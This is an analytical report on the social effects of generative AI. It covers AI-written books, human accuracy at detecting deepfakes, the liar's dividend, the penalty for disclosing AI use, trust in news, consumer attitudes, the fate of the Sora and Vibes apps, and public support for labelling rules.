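Reimers and Waldfogel provide the best test of this view, and their results support it moderately. The 200 most-read new books in each category and month were no better than before the AI boom, but lower-ranked books were. People who read only bestsellers therefore gained nothing, but those who like obscure subjects had more decent books to choose from. They also estimated how AI books affected consumer surplus, the benefit readers get from books beyond what they pay. They inferred how much readers value each book from how many of them use it. By this estimate, AI books raised the surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024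 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

The estimated gain in surplus for 2025 ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how interchangeable books are to readers. If one romance is much like another, an extra romance adds little. The estimate was much higher in the first version of the paper, from January 2026, in which Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. They inferred AI's effect from the growth in releases. For the May version, they used a detector to see which books contained AI text, and in the latest version they call the gain only modest.

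A more basic limit is that, in the method Reimers and Waldfogel use, even a useless book can't reduce readers' surplus, because the formula leaves out time spent searching. This bears directly on the dispute with Zhang and Zhang. The 7 percent gain doesn't account for any harm from clutter, so it can't show that the clutter is harmless. If readers lost more than that through extra time spent searching, the AI boom would have hurt them overall.

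There is some indirect evidence that AI-generated books have not made good books much harder to find. If they had, readers should be finding fewer of the books without AI text, but the number of these books and their average readership stayed about the same. They did earn less each in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of genre fiction, but authors might be keeping their readers by charging less.

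CGTrader's figures also support the idea that buyers ignore what they don't want. AI-generated 3D models sold for about 40 percent of the average price, judging by their shares of purchases and revenue, and buyers who had tried AI generation most often said the results were not good enough. CGTrader presents this as a victory for human designers, whose work makes up most of its sales.

It also reports that over the year the supply of models grew by 18.5 percent and demand by only 5.1 percent, while average prices fell by 9.7 percent. If those are the prices that buyers paid, total spending fell by about 5 percent and spending per listed model by about 20 percent. AI can't be the main cause, because if AI-generated models made up 17.6 percent of the new ones, they account for only about 3 of the 18.5 points of growth in supply. Human designers, perhaps some of them using AI without declaring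 it, added the rest.

But AI's share of CGTrader's uploads rose to 24.1 percent in the latest month, from about 14.8 percent a year earlier. CGTrader acknowledged to 404 Media that rising AI uploads could make human artists harder to find, even though few people buy the AI-generated 3D models.

AI books are also attracting more readers. In a sample that followed individual authors, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the typical AI book drew about 11 percent as many ratings as the typical book without AI in 2023, and about 22 percent in 2025. When they compared books by the same author, the remaining gap shrank to 35 to 40 percent of its size, because most of it arises from less successful authors being more likely to use AI. If the gap keeps closing, readers will benefit more from the extra books, and human authors will face stronger competition from them.

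## Doubt about what is real

Realistic generated pictures and videos can mislead people in opposite ways. People may believe a fake, such as a clip of a politician taking a bribe, or doubt genuine footage because AI could have made it. Those who often have either experience may come to trust a whole medium less, such as online video or the news. Researchers need to measure these effects separately, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, a campaign that taught people to suspect every video would help them reject fakes but also lead them to reject more real footage.

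### How well people can tell

*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. Each person judged whether portraits, speech recordings or short news articles were real or AI-generated, and half of the items were generated. The researchers analysed the answers of 2,609 people, after excluding those who took an unusual amount of time or gave every item the same rating. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. For portraits, accuracy was 49 percent in the United States, 46 percent in Germany and 50 percent in China. For speech and articles, it was between 51 and 54 percent, except for German speech, where the generated voices sounded robotic and accuracy was 59 percent.

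The portraits came from StyleGAN2, a generator older than today's diffusion tools, so people were already unable to recognise a well-made fake face by 2022. Other kinds of picture took longer to become convincing. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws had largely disappeared.

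People do somewhat better with video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 genuine and 18 generated clips without sound, and participants judged 60 percent correctly. They recognised as generated 79 percent of the clips animated from a still picture, but only 43 percent of those Google's Veo 3 made from a written description. Another company's model made the animated clips, so the gap may reflect the tools more than the method. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them genuine and half made by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5 percent.

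An accuracy score combines believing fakes with doubting genuine material. The table separates them.

| Test | Material | Generated items people accepted as genuine (%) | Genuine items people accepted as genuine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, United States | Portraits | 78 | 74 |
| Frank and colleagues, Germany | Portraits | 79 | 71 |
| Frank and colleagues, China | Portraits | 61 | 61 |
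| Sarfraz and colleagues | Video | 43 | 64 |
| Xue and colleagues | Video | 38 | 63 |

Americans and Germans judged the generated faces to be real slightly more often than the real ones. In the two video tests, people mistook more than a third of the genuine clips for AI, and made this mistake nearly as often as the opposite one. Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that people lean towards assuming AI was involved fits their genuine nature footage, which viewers took for AI about half the time, but not the test as a whole. Their figures imply that the average participant called about 17 of the 36 clips AI-generated, when 18 were.

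These tests probably exaggerate doubt and understate belief, because participants knew that some items were fake, whereas people scrolling through a feed are usually not looking for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) had people watch one set of clips to understand them and another to find the fakes, and suggests that merely knowing a video might be fake changes how people watch it.

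Runway, which sells video generators, tested 1,043 people on 20 five-second clips, half of them made by its Gen-4.5 model. Average accuracy was 57.1 percent. The company emphasised that over 90 percent of participants could not reliably tell real clips from generated ones, because only 9.5 percent got at least 15 right. Twenty clips are too few to judge an individual's ability. If every participant had a 57.1 percent chance of getting each clip right, about 8 percent would still have reached 15 by luck. The test therefore shows that participants did slightly better than chance on average, and it provides little evidence that a minority was much better than the rest.

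Other results vary with the task. *DF26* (2026), a collection of videos for testing detection software, cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies that put human accuracy near chance. But in *An Evaluation of AI-generated Audio-visual Content* (2026), 36 viewers reliably picked out the synthetic clip from a pair. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one. Under the standard theory of such judgements, someone who is right 63 percent of the time on single clips should be right about 68 percent of the time on pairs. Viewers online rarely have a genuine version to compare with the clip they are watching.

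Detection software can only partly help people tell real images and videos from fake ones. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes an experiment in which people did no better than guessing on images of faces, while one algorithm was right about 97 percent of the time. But when about 1,900 people watched short videos of someone talking, they beat the algorithms. Chatbots did much worse in a test by NewsGuard, a media analysis company. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that ChatGPT missed 92 percent of the videos made with Sora and Grok missed 95 percent. Newer chatbots may do better, but someone who asked either of these about a Sora video would usually have been falsely reassured.

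Structured practice can greatly improve people's ability to spot fake faces, according to researchers cited by Pal (2026) in *What happens when AI detectors fail?*. The gains from training have been smaller for text. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent in one study, although in another, people who use chatbots for writing every day recognised generated articles very well.

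### How well people think they can tell

Most Americans want to be able to tell where content came from, and over half doubt that they can. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 76 percent called being able to tell extremely or very important, but 53 percent were not too or not at all confident that they could. Only 12 percent were extremely or very confident.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 US citizens from its opt-in panel a similar question in April 2026. Thirty-five percent thought they could always or usually tell a video of a real person from one created by AI. The figure was 31 percent for both photos and voices, 25 percent for text and 22 percent for music.

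Whether those 35 percent are overconfident depends on what they mean by "usually". Most participants in Xue and colleagues' test were right more often than not, but only about the best quarter, who averaged 82 percent, were right four times out of five.

Before the test, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 61.9 percent right on average, and they got 62.5 percent. On average, they overrated themselves only in comparison with others, placing themselves about 13 places out of 100 higher than they ranked. But the weakest quarter expected 59 percent and got 45, while the best quarter expected 64 percent and got 82.

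Much of that pattern is probably due to luck rather than ignorance among the least able. Each person judged only 18 clips, so even if everyone had equal ability, chance would spread the scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, so roughly two-thirds of the variation in scores could be chance. People who had an unlucky run ended up in the weakest quarter, where a reasonable prediction made beforehand looks overconfident.

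Differences between larger groups are more informative. Older participants did worse than younger ones, but their expectations were not correspondingly lower. Frequent users of AI tools did better than others but overestimated themselves by more. Frequent use may therefore make people better at spotting generated video but also too confident in their judgement.

Participants who were more certain than their accuracy justified tended to call clips human-made, and were more willing than others to send those clips to family or friends. They were less willing than others to share clips they thought were AI-made. Xue and colleagues asked about the source just before asking about sharing, which may have made people think about authenticity more than they normally would. The study also can't show that certainty causes sharing. If it does, people who feel no need to check a clip are the most likely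 to pass on a fake as genuine.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term before image generators reached the public. The liar needs only an audience that knows fakes exist. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily argues that the liar's dividend is a bigger worry than people being fooled by fakes.

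To see where the advantage comes from, suppose that 100 embarrassing recordings of politicians appear. Every politician in a fake recording denies that it is real, and so do some of those in genuine ones.

| Situation | Fake recordings | Genuine recordings that the politician denies | Chance that a denial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 2 | 10 of 98 | 17% |
| Fakes are common | 20 | 8 of 80 | 71% |
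| Fakes are common and most guilty politicians deny | 20 | 48 of 80 | 29% |

When fakes are rare, a sensible voter disbelieves most politicians who say a damaging video of them is fake. When fakes are common, most such denials are true, so voters have reason to believe them. If 20 politicians deny a video truthfully and eight guilty ones lie, voters will tend to believe the eight as well. If lying works, more of the guilty will do it, and voters who notice will stop believing denials. Lying then becomes less useful, but people who are the victims of fakes also lose their defence.

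The main experimental test is *The Liar's Dividend* by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals, and some also saw a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The false dismissal raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal, and it worked better than an apology or silence. It had little effect on people who had seen video of the scandal, and it did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

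Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments before the public could generate convincing video from a text prompt. People then had good reason to treat video as stronger evidence than a written report, but that reason is weaker now. Viewers in recent tests often rejected genuine clips, which suggests that a denial might work better against video today. Only repeating the experiments with current audiences would show whether it does.

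Labels can also cast doubt on genuine footage. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried the disclaimer. An opponent who got a genuine recording falsely labeled as AI could therefore gain something like the liar's dividend without having to deny that the recording was real.

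### Political advertisements

In October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, 43 percent of American voters in a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Rafferty had first given the figure as 40 percent.

The poll measures how many people believe they were fooled, which could be higher or lower than the number who were. People who are still fooled by an advertisement can't report it. Others may report being fooled when they were only briefly confused or mistook a genuine advertisement for a fake. The 43 percent also can't be compared with the 55 percent of voters who told Morning Consult in October 2024 that they had seen AI-generated misinformation (MacKenzie, *Polling shows most voters say they’ve been exposed to AI misinformation*). Seeing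 a fake is different from being fooled by one, so the lower figure doesn't mean that voters became harder to fool.

KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) describes a Utah Valley University study in which fake videos changed opinions as much as genuine ones did. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that an advertisement's emotional effect can last even when voters recognise it as synthetic. If so, teaching people to detect fakes would protect them only partly.

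Campaigns also take a risk by using AI openly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that left and right both seem to distrust AI, and that a candidate who uses it to present an opponent's real words may lose credibility they would have kept by quoting the words alone. According to FiftyPlusOne, 20 percent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to make an advertisement entirely with AI without disclosing it, compared with 11 percent of Democratic consultants and 6 percent of nonpartisan ones. With disclosure, the shares were 68, 56 and 41 percent.

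### What honesty about AI costs

The disclosure penalty applies to people and organisations as well as to pictures. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 people judged a person or organisation, such as a professor, a designer or an investment fund, that did or did not disclose using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises the results as showing that disclosure reduced trust by making the work seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with how such work should be done. The penalty appeared whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved.

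Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Someone deciding whether to disclose therefore has to weigh a sure but smaller loss of trust against the risk of a larger one. For example, if admitting AI use lowers a client's trust in a designer by 10 points and getting caught lowers it by 30, staying silent loses less trust on average when the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Since most people can barely tell generated work from human work, the chance will often be lower than that.

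Users who disclose AI use therefore face a penalty that most of those who keep quiet avoid. As with artists, each exposure of undisclosed use also brings more suspicion on people who never used AI. A law requiring disclosure would remove the temptation to hide AI use only if someone could enforce it, and Schilke and Reimann found a penalty for disclosure whether or not it was compulsory.

The penalty may depend partly on the setting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people distrusted texts they thought AI had written when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI texts. Most feeds, bookshops and inboxes now contain such a mix. If AI involvement became normal in a particular kind of work, such as translating product manuals, disclosing it might bring little penalty. This is less likely in work that people value for its author.

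### Suspicion in book reviews

Some book reviewers suspect that AI wrote a book even when no one has told them so. Amazon asks people who self-publish to declare AI-generated text but does not show the answer to buyers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestselling books, collected in February and March 2026. An AI model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. It flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4 percent, which an author of the study then checked by hand.

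Two of those 38 were not about AI, and excluding them would lower the share to 4.2 percent. The sample also includes only the critical reviews that other buyers found most helpful, so the share among all reviews must be much smaller. Thirteen of the 38 accusations came from just 37 reviews of books about generative AI. The rate for all other books was about 3 percent, and for American history it was under 1 percent.

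Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult. They mean that a book is repetitive or shallow, not necessarily that a chatbot wrote it. Two such reviews were of books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence. Reviewers seem more likely to use the insult when a book is about AI. Among those who complained strongly of shallow content, 13 percent also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4 percent when it was about history, self-help or gardening.

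Other accusations rest on evidence that a buyer could check, such as an author who seems not to exist, pictures of the wrong plants in a herbal guide, or a figure in a colouring book with leaves growing out of its head. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and for four of those the reviewers cited evidence of this kind. Agreement alone is weaker support, because reviewers may copy one another or share a prejudice.

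If a bookshop used reviews to find undisclosed AI and put a warning on every book with one accusation, it would punish human authors for dull prose, and authors who write about AI would suffer most. A rule that required several reviewers and checkable evidence would wrongly flag fewer books but miss well-edited AI ones. People also rely on conflicting clues. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas experienced chatbot users in another study treated perfect grammar as one.

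Suspicion did not seem to hurt sales rank. The flagged books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, the most accused book, averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although half of its 18 most helpful critical reviews alleged that AI wrote it. Since the sample contains only bestsellers, it can't show whether accusations kept other books off the lists.

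### Trust in news

Trust in news is low in many countries, but generated content can't be the main reason, because most of the fall came before image generators became public in 2022. The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 2016, and was 28 percent in 2025.

International figures show a similar pattern. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford surveys online news users in nearly 50 countries every year. The share who said they trusted most news most of the time was 44 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40 percent in 2023. It stayed at 40 percent in 2024 and 2025, while generated video went from a novelty to a mass-market product. In 2025 the share ranged from 67 percent in Finland to 22 percent in Greece and Hungary, although people in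 all three countries can see the same fakes. Local politics, press ownership and past scandals better explain a gap that wide.

Generated content could still have a smaller effect, hidden by opposing changes. The best evidence for such an effect is a field experiment that Campante, Durante and colleagues ran in 2025 with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers then trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but visited its website more often in the following days. Readers who can't judge a picture by eye have more reason to go to a publisher that checks its pictures.

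Surveys alone can't show whether generated content lowers trust. A person who distrusts journalists may be quicker to call a genuine photograph fake, so suspicion and low trust would appear together even if generated content had no effect on trust. Frank and colleagues found that people's general trust in others was related to how well they judged all three kinds of media they tested.

Using AI may damage news organisations more than fakes made by strangers do. Most of Pew's respondents said they would trust an informative article less if they learned that AI had written it. The preference for human reporting predates chatbots. In an earlier experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, people rated identical news articles higher when they were labelled as written by a person rather than a computer.

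## Why people use tools they disapprove of

More Americans are using generative AI, although most of the public remains wary of it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026. As of August 2024, 33 percent had ever tried one. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half.

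In the February survey, 24 percent of adults, or about half of chatbot users, used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. In April, YouGov found that 31 percent of people had ever used any AI tool to create or edit images, while 37 percent would not consider it. For videos, 13 percent had done so and 49 percent would not consider it.

### Whether users and critics are the same people

About 31 percent of adults nationally have made images with AI, and 49 percent would like a painting less if AI had made it. These figures would be unsurprising if the two groups were entirely separate, which is possible because the shares add up to less than 100 percent.

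Some adults under 30 probably use AI image tools despite disapproving of them. YouGov found that 44 percent of this age group had made images with AI, and 66 percent told Pew in 2025 that they would like a painting less if they learned that AI had made it. These shares add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of young adults would have to belong to both groups. If use and dislike were unrelated, the overlap would be 29 percent. It is probably smaller, because users tend to be more favourable, at least among the artists whom Lovato and colleagues surveyed.

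This is a rough estimate, since it combines two polls taken ten months apart, and only 179 under-30s answered YouGov's question about images. YouGov broke down the answers by age, sex, income and politics, but not by opinion of AI. Pew Research Center reports that under-30s stand out for using AI and are more likely than older adults to expect it to harm society and themselves, but these results describe the group as a whole, so the users and the pessimists may be different people. A survey that asked the same people about their use and their opinion of AI would show how many critics use the tools.

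### Private gains and shared costs

Someone who generates a picture gets all the benefit and bears almost none of the harm. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much people benefit from chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven randomly assigned amounts between $1 and $500. Half would have accepted about $11. The average valuation was $124.50, because a minority valued the tools highly and 12 percent would have refused even $500.

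Making images seems to add little to the value people place on AI tools. Thirty-six percent of the users made images or other media with AI, but they did not value the tools significantly more than similar people who didn't. The typical user's gain from image generation is therefore probably small, though it can still exceed the tiny share of the harm that falls on that user. A gain this small also suggests that a modest fee or inconvenience would put many people off. However, the offers were hypothetical, and the researchers did not count harm to others.

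A person who cares about the harm to others may still think that abstaining would achieve nothing. That belief is more reasonable for some harms than for others. Developers have already trained their models on artists' work, and one person's refusal won't undo that. Someone who generates a birthday card they would never have paid an illustrator to make takes no commission from anyone. But the argument fails for content flooding, because every extra clip adds to the clutter.

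### A model in which everyone ends up worse off

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how individually sensible choices to use AI can leave even the users worse off. In its model, people pair up to produce something, such as a report, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do their part by hand, have AI do it, or do nothing.

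The researchers assume that AI takes less effort than working by hand and never produces better work. They also assume that people copy whoever is doing better, and that AI output gets worse as more people use it. The reason for the last assumption is model collapse, the tendency of models to lose variety and accuracy when developers train them on generated material. The value of AI work is

*a* = *b* − *mx*

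where *b* is the value of human work, *x* is the share of people using AI, and *m* is the severity of the collapse.

In one of the paper's own settings, *b* is 4.5, *m* is 2, and doing the work costs 2 units of effort by hand or 1.5 with AI. Each person's work gives both partners half its value. The formula then produces these results:

| Share using AI | Value of AI work | Payoff for people working by hand | Payoff for people using AI | Average payoff |
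|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 for the first user | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The average payoff is highest when one person in eight uses AI. People keep switching after that because each of them still gets a higher payoff from AI than from working by hand. They stop when half use AI and the two payoffs are equal. By then everyone gets a tenth less than before AI existed, but nobody can gain by going back to working by hand on their own.

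Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would do the work without it and collapse is severe enough that some keep working by hand. They call such work "poetry". AI always raises welfare for "busy-work", such as transcribing recordings, which nobody would do without it. But if people who get used to AI for busy-work then use it for poetry too, the total loss can grow.

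Baumann and colleagues' weakest assumption is that quality falls as use spreads. Image and video generators have improved a lot since 2022 while their use grew, although training on generated material may have slowed that improvement. The researchers also assume that everyone faces the same costs, and conclude that a lasting mix of human and AI work is a sign of harm. Real markets can have such a mix simply because drawing is easier for illustrators than for accountants.

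The model leaves out displaced artists, deception and the time people spend searching through clutter. Clutter could produce a similar trap without model collapse, as in the earlier example of clips on a video platform.

### Testing whether people would rather nobody had a product

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested for this kind of trap among more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers first asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question but told the students that other participants at their university would also get offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to receive, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. To encourage honest answers,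 the researchers told students that their answers would determine whether they later received a real offer.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users needed if others also got offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| What all students, including non-users, would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

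The answers to the first question alone would suggest that TikTok was worth $55 a month to the average user. The answers to the third show that the same users would, on average, pay to be rid of it if everyone else gave it up too. Among students who used an app but wanted it gone, the most common reason given for using it was fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about Maps as a check, because it has no social side, and only 5 percent would have preferred a world without it.

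The result depends partly on how the researchers asked. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. College students also differ from most social media users, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge.

Nobody appears to have applied all three steps to generative AI. The closest study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), deals with chatbots for schoolwork. In its main experiment, 993 American parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month premium subscription for their teenager, worth $60, depending on what share of other teenagers used AI. The amount rose by more than 60 percent as that share went from 20 to 80 percent.

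The researchers also told about half the parents that students with access to AI had scored nearly 20 percent worse on a later test taken without it. This raised the share who would prefer that no student could use AI from 44 to 57 percent, but it made almost no difference to what parents would pay. In a second experiment, in which parents did not first read about AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

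Parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI most often said the child might otherwise fall behind, though only about a fifth gave this reason. Others may have had the same worry but not written it down. Imagining more teenagers using AI did not make parents think better of it, since about the same share supported a ban whether they imagined 20 or 80 percent of teenagers using it.

Like pupils whose classmates use chatbots, freelance designers may fall behind if their competitors generate drafts and they don't. Artists whose employers press them to use AI are in much the same position. But someone who makes a cartoon of their dog is not competing with anyone, so fear of falling behind explains little casual use. To test whether illustrators feel trapped into using image generators because their competitors do, researchers could ask how much they would need to be paid to give up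 the tools if no one else did, and then how much if every illustrator in their market gave them up.

### Disliking some uses and not others

If people object to particular uses of AI rather than to the tools themselves, that would explain some of the apparent contradiction. YouGov's April respondents minded AI visual effects far less than AI actors, and they also distinguished between other uses in film.

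| Use of AI in making a film | Acceptable (%) | Unacceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 65 | 22 |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 47 | 32 |
| Making trailers | 41 | 42 |
| Writing the script | 33 | 50 |
| Making a whole film without human actors or writers | 23 | 57 |

In the same survey, 59 percent thought public AI tools should not be allowed to generate realistic images of public figures. Someone who holds that view can use the same tool to restore a family photograph without contradiction, because a picture that nobody else sees doesn't deceive anyone or clutter a feed. Many uses are private in this way, and about half of chatbot users told Pew they used chatbots for fun.

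This explanation doesn't work for people who object to how developers trained the models. If it was wrong to take artists' work without permission, someone who makes a private picture benefits from that wrong as much as someone who makes an advertisement. People with this objection who still use the tools must either think that their own use makes no difference or care more about convenience than about the objection.

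### Why other people don't use the tools

Disapproval may also keep people from using the tools at all. Pew gave the 51 percent of adults who do not use chatbots a list of five possible reasons for not using them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason (%) | Minor reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60 | 23 |
| Concerned about personal information | 54 | 24 |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45 | 30 |
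| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 26 |
| Others would judge them | 3 | 11 |

Fear of disapproval seems to be a minor reason for not using chatbots, though people may not like to admit that it influences them. It may matter more in some professions. An illustrator whose clients ban generated work can lose a career by using it, whereas most of Pew's non-users risk nothing comparable. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over do not use chatbots, and many of them probably don't know anyone who would criticise them for using one.

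Pew did not include harm to artists, jobs or the environment in its list of reasons for not using chatbots, so the results can't show how many people refuse on principle. Some people with such objections may have answered that they were not interested. The question was also about chatbots in general, and someone could use one for recipes but refuse to make pictures with it. Sixty-seven percent of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

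### Advertisements, games and films

In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 1,539 Americans, reported in BrianFagioli's *50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid GenAI Content*, half said they would rather do business with brands that keep generative AI out of advertising and other material for customers. In YouGov's survey, 53 percent said an AI-generated character would make them less interested in a live-action film, and 6 percent said more interested.

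People sacrifice nothing by giving these answers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's computer game experiment, each offer also determined the designer's bonus, so buyers could have rewarded human designers by offering more. Knowing that AI had designed a game did not significantly lower offers, though few people probably feel strongly about who designs a one-minute game.

A boycott by a small share of customers can cancel out what a company saves by using AI. Suppose a company earns $10 a year from each of its two million customers and saves $200,000 by generating its advertisements. It would lose more than it saved if over 20,000 customers, or 1 percent, left. If half of its customers prefer brands that avoid AI, only one in 50 of that half would have to leave. Testing whether they do would require sales figures from before and after such a campaign, compared with those of a similar company that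 had not used AI, because surveys of intentions don't measure what customers actually do.

People also can't boycott generated work unless they can identify it. Only 39 percent of YouGov's respondents thought they could tell if a film included an AI-generated character. Books with substantial AI text reached about a fifth of sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, and none carried a disclosure. Generated work sells poorly where shops label it, as CGTrader does with 3D models, but buyers there complain mainly about quality.

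### What happened to Sora and Vibes

Apps that offered feeds of generated video provide better evidence than surveys because people had to choose to install them. OpenAI's Sora reached the top of the US App Store soon after its launch at the end of September 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reports the analytics company Appfigures' estimates of Sora's monthly downloads up to January, and Ubergizmo (2026) gives the figure for February.

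| Month | Sora downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 |
| November 2025 | 3.2 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 1.1 |

Downloads measure new users, so they could fall while existing users stayed. But users' spending was falling too, and most apps do well in December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. Besides saving computing power, the company wanted to narrow its focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

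Public disapproval may have contributed to Sora's closure. The app had filled with deepfakes of celebrities and political leaders, and AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentions the alarm it caused in Hollywood. But Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) explains that OpenAI also dropped plans for video in ChatGPT, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that it scheduled an end to the service that let other companies build on its video model. If public anger about the feed had been the main problem, OpenAI could have closed the app and kept its business customers. Its decision to leave video altogether fits a shortage of computing power better.

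Meta launched Vibes, a feed of generated videos, in its Meta AI app on 25 September 2025. *Meta AI app surges past 2.7 million daily users* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the app had 2.7 million daily users by 17 October, up from about 775,000 four weeks earlier. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta AI's mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users*, Meta may have promoted the app on Facebook and Instagram, so the rise does not show how many people came for the videos.

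In early 2026 Meta began testing Vibes as a separate app, citing "strong early traction" in a statement quoted in Briefly's *Meta's Planning to Launch a Standalone AI Video App*. AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimates that by summer the Android version had about 1.4 million installs but only 136,000 monthly users, a tiny audience for a company with Meta's reach. Meta has kept investing, and in July it released new image and video generators, described in its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*.

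Neither app's record shows a boycott. Sora's downloads rose for two months while complaints about deepfakes were at their strongest, then fell as they might for any novelty. Both records do suggest that few people keep returning to a feed of only generated video. Deezer's listeners also seldom choose generated music when the service does not recommend it. On TikTok, however, generated clips appear unrequested among the others, and a viewer can be sure of avoiding them only by giving up the whole feed.

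## How disapproval reaches platform rules, contracts and law

People who give up AI tools still see generated clips, but they can ask for rules that bind everyone, and most Americans want such rules. In a poll of 1,509 US adults reported in Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025), 71 percent favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. Only 6 percent were opposed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The question left out drawbacks such as the cost of enforcement or the risk of labelling human work by mistake. Support would probably shrink in a real debate, but it would start from a large majority.

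Many people want certain AI images banned. In early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on X, was producing large numbers of images that undressed real women. That month, according to YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 80 percent of US citizens thought public AI tools should not make "undressed" images of real adults, and 63 percent objected to realistic images of public figures. In YouGov's April survey, 59 percent objected to realistic images of public figures, a change small enough to be chance. Women were more likely than men to support banning such images, 70 percent compared with 56 percent.

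Many US adults have little confidence in the government or companies to handle AI well. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67 percent had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in August 2024. The figure for US companies developing and using AI responsibly was 59 percent in both surveys. This distrust may partly explain why labels are popular, since anyone can see whether a label is there.

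AI also matters less to voters than these figures suggest. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* ranks it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, although it had risen more in importance than any other issue over the previous year. General concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, so people seem to hold much the same opinions but care about them more.

When voters rank an issue low, small groups with a lot at stake have an advantage. Suppose a labelling law were worth $2 a year to each of 260 million American adults and cost an industry $20 million a year. The public would gain 26 times what the industry lost, but hardly anyone would write to a senator over $2, while the industry would hire lobbyists.

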